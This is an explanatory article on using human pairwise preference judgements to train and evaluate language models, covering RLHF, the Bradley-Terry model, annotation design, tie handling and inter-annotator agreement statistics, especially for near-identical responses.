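# Human judgements as the reference for preferences between language model responses, and their limits when the responses are very similar

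## What a human preference judgement is and what it is used to settle

A human preference judgement is a person's decision about which of two language model responses to the same prompt is better. AI developers and researchers collect thousands of these judgements, and millions on some public websites, because most requests to a chatbot, such as a request for a cover letter, have no answer key. Developers then use the collected judgements (the human reference, for short) as a standard. They train models towards the responses people preferred, and they trust an automatic grader to the extent that it picks the same responses as people do. This is reasonable enough when one response is plainly better. How useful the judgements are when the two responses barely differ is much less clear, and depends a good deal on what someone wants to settle with them.

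### From a click to a label

Suppose someone asks, "How long do I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?", and two models answer.

- Response A: "Six minutes in boiling water, then into cold water."
- Response B: "Lower the egg into boiling water and leave it for about six minutes. Then cool it under the tap, or it will go on cooking in its shell."

Two responses to the same prompt form a preference pair. An annotator, a person who judges responses for a study or dataset, sees them side by side without the models' names and clicks a button to record a judgement. In the audit that *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes, annotators had four options: A is better, B is better, tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, annotators also recorded preference strength (how much better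 the chosen response is) and wrote their reasons.

An annotator who chooses response B may have liked its tip about cooling, or may have taken the longer answer for the more careful one. A typical training set keeps only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call this record a triplet and take it as their starting point in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The triplet doesn't record why the annotator chose B or how close she came to choosing A, and it cannot represent a tie.

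Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such records to train a language model on people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots. Contractors first wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team trained a reward model on those comparisons, then tuned the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

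A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. It replaces human annotators during training, when there are too many new responses for people to read. An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model prompted to read a request and two responses and name the better one. It doesn't need to be trained on annotators' choices, though people usually want to know how well its choices match theirs.

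### Four uses, and what each needs from a label

In the egg example, the judgement is used to label a training pair. One wrong label does little harm, because the reward model fits its scores to tens of thousands of comparisons and random errors in opposite directions largely cancel. But if annotators habitually mistake length for care, their errors don't cancel, and the reward model will learn to reward length. Training therefore needs labels that are right on average within each kind of pair, not just across the whole dataset.

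People also spot-check machine-made pairs. Human labels are expensive, so some teams have a program write one good response and one worse one, which determines the label. *RankJudge* (2026), for instance, builds pairs of conversations in which one side is meant to be unambiguously worse, and people then audit the result. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a user's stored preferences should shape an answer, two annotators judged 200 pairs with the original labels hidden. Both confirmed the original label on 180 pairs. On 16 others, whose situations the team had revised before the annotation, both confirmed the opposite label. These rates apply to the revised sample, not to the benchmark's original 1,227 pairs.

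An audit of this sort needs the right answer on each pair it covers. If annotators confirm 90% of the labels, the other 10% may be wrong, or the annotators may have misjudged those pairs, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

Testing reward models and LLM judges requires equally reliable labels. The test measures how often the model picks the response labelled as better, so every wrong label turns a correct choice into an error. If one label in ten is wrong, a flawless judge scores 90%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of reward models, avoids some of this problem by relying on correctness instead of taste. Most of its items set one correct response against three incorrect ones, which also lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues chose this design partly because pairwise preferences, whether from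 people or language models, introduce subjectivity into the target.

The remaining use is to compare two models, for which only the average judgement matters. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. The public voting site that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced also combines many judgements. A user asks a question, two anonymous models answer, and the user's vote counts towards a ranking. The site, now called Arena, had counted more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

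Individual votes can be wrong without changing which model wins, as long as the errors are random. Suppose people prefer model A on 60% of prompts, but one vote in five is randomly cast for the wrong model. Model A then gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the votes. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6, but it still wins. A bias towards one model, however, can change the winner. If A's true share is 52% and voter bias moves 3 points to B, A gets 49% and loses. Collecting more votes would only make this wrong result look more certain.

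*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows how much a judge's agreement with individual votes can differ from its agreement with the ranking those votes produce. Five LLM judges re-judged 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models, each with one human vote. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with the individual votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Yet its ranking put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of models in the same order as the votes did. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and matched the votes on 21 of the 36 pairs, little better than the 18 expected from a random order. A judge with low agreement on single comparisons may therefore rank models well or badly, and one has to check its ranking to find out. Some of the low agreement may also come from the voters, since a single user can click carelessly, and Han and Kim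 say they cannot separate that from a bias the judges share.

A few wrong votes can change a ranking when the leading models are close. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, removing 0.003% of the human preferences on Chatbot Arena can change which model comes first. That is a worst case, in which someone removes exactly the votes that most affect the ranking. Still, a first place that depends on so few votes is weak evidence that the model is the best.

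### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from clicks to scores, both reward models and rankings usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score r and supposes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, and gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time (a gap of 1) and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

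Training a reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. The penalty for each click is −log P(chosen over rejected). When the scores differ by 2, the penalty is 0.13 for a click on the higher-scored response and 2.13 for a click on the other. When they differ by 0.2, the penalties are 0.60 and 0.80. So when the model already scores a pair as nearly equal, either click is about equally surprising, and one click is weak evidence. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, training still finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The basic formula does not allow ties, but extended versions do.

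The preference margin is how far the probability lies from one half. A score gap of 2 gives a margin of 0.38, and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.05. A reward model scores each response, so a probability of 55% means that about 55 in 100 clicks on that pair would go to response A. A ranking such as Arena's scores each model, so 55% is an average over many prompts. A comparison of two models with a margin of 0.10 or less (a gap of about 0.4 or less) is a near-tie comparison. Every pair in it may still be easy to judge, for example if model A writes clearly better code and model B writes clearly better letters.

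### Three kinds of close pair

A close pair is a preference pair whose responses are hard to rank. That can come about in quite different ways.

The responses may have nearly the same wording. If one model writes "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and the other writes "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C," a person choosing between them is choosing a word order.

Two responses can also be worded differently and be equally good. Asked for a quick dinner for two, one model suggests a mushroom omelette with salad and the other suggests lentil soup with toast. The responses share almost no words, but neither is better. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 prompts of this kind, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is larger than the spread of scores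 among the right answers.

However, people can still disagree about two responses of equal merit. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) distinguishes pairs where no principle favours either response from pairs where two principles favour different responses. For someone in pain, "Take an aspirin" is the more directly helpful reply, while "See a doctor" defers to an expert. Two annotators can hold firm and opposite views on that pair, which is unlikely when no principle favours either response. It can also be hard to establish that two responses are equally good. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), three experts sorted responses into groups of equal quality, and on deliberately hard cases their sorting matched the automatic one for 79.8% of pairs.

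In the third kind, the responses look alike, but one contains an error with consequences. For example, a user asks two models how much paracetamol an adult may take. One answers "One or two 500 mg tablets at a time, and no more than eight in 24 hours." The other gives the same answer but with "eighteen" instead of "eight". Test designers build such pairs on purpose. The coding items in *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, pair correct code with a buggy version.

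When annotators split evenly on a pair, there may be no correct ranking, or they may have missed a difference that matters. Neither the omelette nor the soup is the correct choice, so a split vote is the accurate result. One of the tablet answers is right and the other could put someone in hospital, but hurried annotators who miss the extra syllable will also divide about evenly. The Bradley-Terry model will then fit a gap near zero for both pairs, which describes the votes correctly but does not show whether a correct ranking exists. Measuring how similar the texts are does not show this either, because the tablet answers differ by one word, while the harmless boiling-water answers differ in the order of all their words. Telling these cases apart requires someone who knows what a correct answer would be.

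### What has to hold before a label counts as the truth

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind treating a label as the truth about a pair: the person has a preference, the annotation task captures it, and combining annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They think this is a fair approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. The assumptions are more doubtful for close pairs, and which ones are most doubtful depends on the kind of close pair.

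An annotator may have no preference between the two sentences about boiling water and click on one only because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

In the tablet example, annotators do have a preference, since almost all of them would choose the safe dose if they noticed the difference. If an annotator picks the other response, the task has failed to capture what she wants. A less obvious problem is that the question "which is better?" leaves each annotator to decide whether better means more accurate, kinder or shorter. As Buyl and colleagues point out, the recorded choice does not show which principle she put first.

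When two responses are equally good, a majority vote among an odd number of people still produces a winner if they cannot call a tie. If 55% of annotators would choose A, a panel of three voting independently will choose A about 57% of the time, so two such panels will give the same label on only 51% of pairs like this. If 88% would choose A, two panels will agree 92% of the time. A larger panel makes the label on the 55% pair more repeatable, but if the disagreement is one of principle, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds it sometimes is, the majority label only shows which view was more common on the panel. In the tablets example, a larger panel helps only if at least one member reads the word "eighteen".

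## Designing the comparison that annotators will make

Before annotation starts, the team running the study has to decide what "better" means, which answers annotators can choose from, how to lay out the screen, whom to ask and how many people should judge each pair. Most sensible designs will produce the same label when one response is plainly better, but these choices can determine the label when the responses are close.

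### The criterion

If the team doesn't define "better", each annotator picks their own criterion, and that choice can easily change the label. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), crowd workers compared clips from two music generators and chose which clip they preferred for fidelity (roughly, how clean it sounds) and which for musicality. The two preferences matched on only 61% of pairs.

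Some researchers deliberately leave the criterion open. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, told annotators to judge "quality" without defining it, to allow for personal interpretations. Developers building training sets usually want more uniform labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 pairs from Nvidia, told annotators to penalise responses in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments and followed an established style. Rules like these settle many close pairs. If two functions both work and only one has comments, the annotator chooses the one with comments. The label then reflects the guideline at least as much as the annotator's own taste, which anyone reusing the dataset needs to know.

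Clearer guidelines probably make annotators agree more. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that agreement on helpfulness rose during collection from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 (weighted kappa counts large disagreements as worse than small ones). They had clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how helpful a response can be when the request is unclear. But they had also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest and kept only the three closest answers on each item, so it is not known how much of the rise came from the clearer guidelines.

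When the concern is a hidden error, a preference question may be the wrong one to ask. For the two paracetamol answers, asking "Is either dose wrong?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" directs the annotator to check the doses, which are all that matters in this case.

### Four answer formats

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the egg pair, in which response A is short and response B explains why the egg needs cooling. Ana slightly prefers B because of the explanation. Ben sees no difference that he cares about. Carla slightly prefers A because it is shorter. The same three opinions can be recorded differently under each format.

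| Format | Ana | Ben | Carla | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | B | B (a guess) | A | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| Choice with a tie option | B | Tie | A | Even |
| Preference strength, no tie option | B slightly better | B slightly better (a guess) | A slightly better | One third of a point towards B, which rounds to zero |
| Separate ratings out of 5 | A 4, B 4 | A 4, B 4 | A 5, B 4 | A ahead, 4.33 to 4.00 |

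**Forced choice** records only which response the annotator picked, so Ben's guess looks exactly like Ana's preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* argues that a tie button lets annotators avoid deciding, while having to choose makes them look harder at small differences. Its data gives this some support. The annotators had already rated each response for helpfulness, and on pairs with equal ratings they still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

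However, chance would produce some of that consistency. The team collected three to five answers per pair, kept the three most similar, averaged them and rounded. If three people each click one of the two "slightly better" buttons at random, all three will match a quarter of the time. If five people do so, at least three must match, so keeping the three most similar answers would always produce a consistent preference.

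**A tie option** separates Ben, who has no preference, from Ana and Carla, who disagree. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a listening study of software that cleans up recordings, includes "no preference" for this reason. It cites earlier work in which a tie option tended to make results more precise, but says the option's effects are debated. A hurried annotator may click "tie" instead of reading closely. People use the button more when models are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate on Chatbot Arena of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models and 21.1% in near-tie comparisons.

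A single tie button doesn't record whether both responses were good or both were bad. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, let listeners choose "both good" or "both bad" instead. The team must also decide how to count ties. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, counts a tie as half a win. With 400 wins, 200 ties and 200 losses, this method gives a win rate of 62.5%, while dropping the ties gives 66.7%.

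**Preference strength** shows whether Ana and Carla disagree slightly or seriously. Cohere's annotators could call a response slightly or much better, and the team found that this extra detail did not change how models ranked but helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

Preference strength is hard to compare across groups of annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators judged the general, science and coding pairs, and their labels cluster around "better". Annotators from another vendor, Translated, judged the multilingual pairs, and their labels cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the models differed less on them. "Slightly better" may therefore not mean the same thing in both sets of labels.

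**Separate ratings** are the only format of the four that shows whether both responses are good. They also need fewer judgements when there are many responses. Ten responses to one prompt require 10 ratings but 45 comparisons. However, the scale is coarse, which is a weakness on close pairs. Ana prefers B by less than a whole point, so her ratings don't record the preference, and the result then depends on Carla's willingness to give a 5.

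### Does comparing work better than rating?

Researchers often assume that comparing two things is easier than rating each one, so annotators who compare will agree more. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on language model responses and found no such advantage. They took 720 pairs from a dataset published by Anthropic and gave each pair to two of 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Each annotator judged the same responses at two different times, once by rating them individually from 1 to 5 and once by choosing A, B or neither and saying how large the difference was.

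The two annotators agreed on 59% of pairs when they compared responses, and on 54% when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out preferences from the ratings instead. When "no preference" is counted as compatible with either side, agreement was higher for ratings (86%) than for comparisons (81%). Kappa was nearly the same, at 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings.

The formats were not interchangeable, however. The same annotator expressed the same preference under both formats on only 60% of pairs. The sets of pairs that caused strong disagreement under each format overlapped by about a quarter. Some of that difference must be chance, since each pair had only two annotators, but it is still a reason not to call a pair contentious based on one format.

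Results from machine translation are a little more favourable to comparison. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the output of systems of similar quality in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two, with "about the same" as an option. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted like kappa but can cover any number of annotators.

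| Format | Alpha, Chinese–English | Alpha, English–German | Tie rates | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% and 7% | Baseline |
| Mark errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% and 12% | About 20% more |
| Pick the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% and 16% | About 60% less |

Simply picking the better translation barely improved agreement. Agreement improved considerably only when translators marked errors with both translations in view, and only for English–German. This is probably because translators became more consistent. When both Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way in 68% of cases if they saw the translations together, compared with 27% if they saw them one at a time. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 and side-by-side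 translations in 2024.

Song and colleagues conclude that picking a winner is cheap but can miss subtle differences. One English–German comparison of two systems with very similar texts supports this. The same system came out significantly ahead under both error-marking formats. When translators only picked a winner, they called a tie 37% of the time, and the other system came out ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.26). Picking a winner is not always less sensitive, though. In a Chinese–English comparison of two systems with similar texts, it revealed a clear difference (p < 0.001), while neither form of error marking did (p = 0.28 and 0.23).

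The strongest result in favour of comparing rather than rating comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with ties allowed in the comparisons. The experts agreed more when comparing. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement on single pairs, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared whole rankings of 50 paintings, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Each of Zhao and colleagues' experts compared each painting with about 24 others on every criterion but rated it only once, so more of the noise in the comparisons could cancel out. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Even so, a format that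 gives a stable ranking of many items may not give a reliable label for one pair of model responses.

A team can also use both formats. Shi, Tjandra and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Audio*, had listeners rate two outputs of Meta's sound-separation models side by side and then choose the one they preferred, with no tie option. They report better agreement than with either ratings or preferences alone, though they give no figure for it. The gap between the two ratings also grew by about 0.15 points. A wider gap makes close pairs easier to separate statistically, but it is not necessarily more accurate, because listeners may have stretched their ratings to match the preference they were about to give.

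Shi and colleagues found that judging outputs side by side, rather than rating them one at a time, reduced the uncertainty about differences between models by up to 20%, which they estimate cuts costs by about 30%. But each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a plain comparison. They also found that an output got lower ratings when it appeared next to a better one. Side-by-side ratings are therefore not fully independent, and a team that needs to know whether a response is good enough on its own should have annotators rate it alone.

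### The screen

Annotators may favour a response because of where it appears. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The team could not tell whether annotators were influenced by what they had read last or whether stronger models had supplied more of the second responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators preferred the first response, by 43% to 37%, but had also rated each response on its own. The first responses received higher individual ratings, so Dsouza and Kovatchev attributed the preference to quality rather than position.

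The usual protection against position bias is to randomise the order of the two responses. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) randomised which of two systems appeared as A in each of 3,180 judgements and stored the assignment. Researchers need that record to tell which system a click on A favoured and to check for position bias afterwards.

On close pairs, it is best to randomise the order of the responses separately for each annotator, not once for each pair. Suppose people with no preference pick the response shown second 60% of the time. If all three members of a panel see the same order, the majority will favour the response shown second 65% of the time, so a larger panel makes the position bias worse. If each member sees a random order, the bias favours each response equally often.

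Teams normally hide the models' names as well, so that a model's reputation doesn't influence the judgement. This is less effective when a response mentions the model's maker or has a recognisable style.

The order of the questions may matter too. In the Indian speech study, listeners gave an overall preference first, and the interface locked it before they judged six specific qualities. This was meant to capture their immediate impression and stop them from adjusting it later to fit their reasons. Cohere's annotators gave their preference last, after they had rated each response and could label common failures. A preference given first is closer to what an ordinary reader would notice, but asking about errors first gives annotators a better chance of catching the word "eighteen" before they choose.

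A more elaborate interface does not guarantee better judgements. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained annotators a new interface that highlighted every occurrence of a selected word in an article and its summaries. Average kappa fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. The highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the task had also changed, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the top ones as the annotator wished, and the annotators had used the old interface for six months. Over the last 100 annotations with the new interface, kappa rose to 0.52.

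All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel they should praise a new tool, which is a good reason to log what people do as well as asking them. The logs also showed that how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting was related to how much they agreed with each other. When two responses are very similar, a record of those changes could reveal hesitation that the final choice doesn't show.

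### Who should judge

The paracetamol pair suggests that close pairs need experts, and the history of machine translation gives this some support. Song and colleagues recount that WMT, an annual evaluation of translation systems, used scores from 0 to 100 from 2016 onwards. As systems improved, high-quality human translations began to score below machine output. To capture subtler differences, the organisers introduced detailed error marking in 2021 and emphasised using experts and showing them the surrounding text. Because the task, the context and the choice of judges changed together, it is unclear how much expertise contributed to any improvement in the judgements.

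Gooding and colleagues likewise cite earlier studies in which crowd workers' judgements of summaries did not correlate with those of experts. But experts don't agree perfectly either. The alphas between 0.22 and 0.36 in the translation study all came from professional translators judging systems chosen for their similar quality.

Teams that build preference datasets have handled annotators' expertise differently. The HelpSteer2 team hired about 1,000 people in the United States who were not expected to know programming or foreign languages, so it removed most prompts that needed either. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. The team behind MultiPref, one of the two datasets used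 in *Diverging Preferences*, judged annotators' expertise by their education. Education is a rough guide, because a history degree is little help with a question about drug doses.

### How many people judge each pair, and whose answers count

With a budget of 3,000 judgements, a team can have one person judge each of 3,000 pairs or three people judge each of 1,000. One judgement per pair covers more prompts but doesn't show whether a second person would agree. The text-to-music study used a compromise in which two more people judged 126 randomly chosen pairs. A majority of the three chose the same answer on 88% of these pairs for musicality and 76% for fidelity.

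MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets have several people judge every pair.

| Dataset | What each annotator records | People per pair | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | A preferred response, slightly or significantly better, or a tie | 4 | 189, through the recruitment site Prolific |
| HelpSteer2 | Ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity | 3, with 2 more after strong disagreement | About 1,000, through Scale AI |
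| HelpSteer2-Preference | Slightly better, better or much better, for either response; or neither is valid | 3 to 5 | Through Scale AI |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same options | 3 to 5 | Over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions, through Scale AI and Translated |

HelpSteer2 added two annotators when the first three gave helpfulness ratings more than 2 points apart. This directs money to items where annotators visibly disagree, and the average was only 3.41 annotators per item. It doesn't help with errors that everyone misses. If all three annotators give both tablet answers a 4, no more annotators are added.

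The HelpSteer teams then discard many of the answers. For both preference datasets, they score the options from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and keep the three scores closest to each other for each pair. If those three span more than 2 points, they drop the pair. Otherwise, they average the three and round the result to a whole number to get the label. For example, if the scores are −3, −1, 2 and 3, they keep −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so they drop the pair.

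This affects close pairs in two ways. First, if five people score a pair −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, the three closest scores are all 1, so the pair gets the same "slightly better" label that a unanimous vote would give. Second, because annotators cannot choose a tie, a label of 0 can only come from opposed answers, such as −1, −1 and 1. It therefore records disagreement rather than a shared judgement that the responses are equally good. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the samples had a label of 0, and the team excluded them. Wang and colleagues kept such pairs in the HelpSteer3-Preference release but did not train reward models on them.

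The filtering also makes annotators appear to agree much more than they did. Weighted kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489 on the original answers. Removing outlying answers and pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and also removing the zero labels raised it to 0.878. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after filtering. A reward model may well learn better from filtered data, but these high figures are weak evidence of how far people agree on close pairs, because the filter removes many of the pairs on which they disagree.

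A team should therefore keep every original answer, even if it trains only on the filtered labels. *Diverging Preferences* could analyse disagreement because the creators of both datasets supplied the individual annotations, including those on HelpSteer2 pairs left out of the original release. For close pairs, it is worth storing which annotator gave each answer, which response came first on their screen, and whether they changed their answer before submitting.

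## Measuring how far annotators agree and what limit that sets

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often people who judge the same preference pairs give the same answer. It shows how repeatable the labels are, and it limits how well any reward model or LLM judge can score against them. But the figure also depends on how a team counts ties, which pairs it leaves out and which statistic it uses.

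### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of response comparisons on which two annotators gave the same answer. With three or more annotators, it is the average across all pairs of annotators. If three annotators split 2 to 1 on which of two responses is better, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so agreement on that comparison is one third.

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 200 pairs and have to choose a response every time.

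| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses A | 73 | 27 |
| Ana chooses B | 27 | 73 |

They agree on 146 pairs, or 73%. However, two people tossing coins would agree on about 100. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if both people clicked at random but kept their overall proportions of A and B. Ana and Ben each chose A half the time, so by chance they would both choose A on 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%. P_e is therefore 0.5, and kappa is 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46, which means they achieved a little under half of the possible improvement on chance.

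Kappa falls when one answer dominates. If Ana and Ben had each chosen A 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 73% would give a kappa of only 0.16. This seldom matters for ordinary comparisons, because randomising the order of the responses keeps A and B roughly balanced, but it matters a great deal in audits of machine-made pairs, where most labels are right. On one question in the audit for *PairPref*, the two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because chance agreement was 97.77%.

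Kappa can depend on how a team records the answers. Suppose two people audit 200 machine-made pairs. Both confirm the label on 190, and each rejects 5 labels that the other confirms, so they agree 95% of the time. If the team records "label right" or "label wrong", kappa is −0.03. If it records whether each person chose A or B, and the better response was equally often in each position, kappa is 0.90. Both figures are correct. The two people nearly always agree on which response is better, but they never agree on which labels are wrong, which is what the audit is meant to find.

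### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

When annotators record preference strength, ordinary kappa treats "slightly better" against "better" as no less of a disagreement than "much better" for opposite responses. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

O is the share of items that the first person scored i and the second scored j, and E is the share expected by chance. With the usual quadratic weights, w is the squared distance between the two scores divided by the squared length of the scale. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes an annotation platform, sets out these weights in full.

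Two annotators judging a close pair may slightly prefer opposite responses, scoring −1 and 1 on the −3 to 3 scale of the HelpSteer preference datasets. Two others may prefer the same response, one slightly and one strongly, scoring 1 and 3. Weighted kappa penalises both disagreements equally because the scores are 2 points apart in each case, although only the first disagreement changes which response is preferred. A team that cares about which response is preferred should also report how often annotators chose the same one.

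The choice of weights can also change kappa substantially. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven AI governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. They matched on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. By a common convention, the first figure is "moderate" agreement and the last is "substantial". The raters' instructions specified quadratic weights before anyone compared the scores, so at least the weights weren't chosen afterwards to give the highest kappa.

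Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between answers to the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between answers drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if they don't all judge the same items, and the team decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. Fleiss' kappa also covers several annotators, but it counts every disagreement equally.

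Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) report both statistics for the same votes in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* Caregivers and domain experts compared AI caregivers' responses to a simulated dementia patient, with three people judging each of 400 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 and alpha was 0.59. For alpha, the researchers treated a tie as the middle category, so one vote for a response and one for a tie counted as a smaller disagreement than one vote for each response.

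### Dropping ties or counting them

Suppose Ana and Ben judge another 100 pairs, this time with a tie button.

| Their answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both choose the same response | 60 |
| Both call a tie | 6 |
| One chooses a response, the other calls a tie | 20 |
| They choose opposite responses | 14 |

If a tie counts as a third answer, the annotators agree on 66 pairs out of 100. If the team drops every pair that anyone called a tie, they agree on 60 out of 74, or 81%. If a tie counts as compatible with either response, they agree on 86%. Kappa also differs with the treatment of ties. Assuming that A and B are equally common, it is 0.45 with ties as a third answer and 0.62 with ties dropped. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for leaving out the pairs that at least one annotator found hard to separate.

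Real data can show a gap of the same size. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench. On the first turn, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties counted and 81% with ties dropped. On the second turn, the figures were 67% and 82%.

Zheng and colleagues also report the number of votes behind each figure, so we can calculate how often people agreed on the excluded comparisons. On the first turn, excluding ties reduces the count from 721 to 479, so 242 comparisons involved at least one tie. The two people gave the same answer on only about 27% of those. One person's tie vote is therefore weak evidence that another person would also call a tie.

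Later papers have calculated other figures from MT-Bench. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% raw agreement between the human judges but an alpha of 0.478, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. Chance agreement cannot fully explain the gap if the two labels were equally common, because 82.7% agreement would then give an alpha of about 0.65. Either one side won much more often, or the alpha includes ties and the percentage does not. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports 53% agreement for the same benchmark. It groups votes by response, not by preference pair, so two people can seem to disagree about a response because they compared it with different alternatives.

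### Published agreement rates

The early figures come from work on training language models on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four outputs. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed about 60% of the time. They noted that there is often no clearly right choice between similar outputs, so even people who understand the task in the same way will disagree.

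A year later, Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked which of two summaries was better. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points) and with their hired labellers 77% of the time (±2 points), excluding comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Chance agreement is 50% with two options, but only 25% with the four that Ziegler and colleagues used. If the choices were balanced, the researchers' 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, almost the same as the 0.47 for Ziegler and colleagues' 60%.

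Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, even though the screening partly selected people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers on how to rank outputs.

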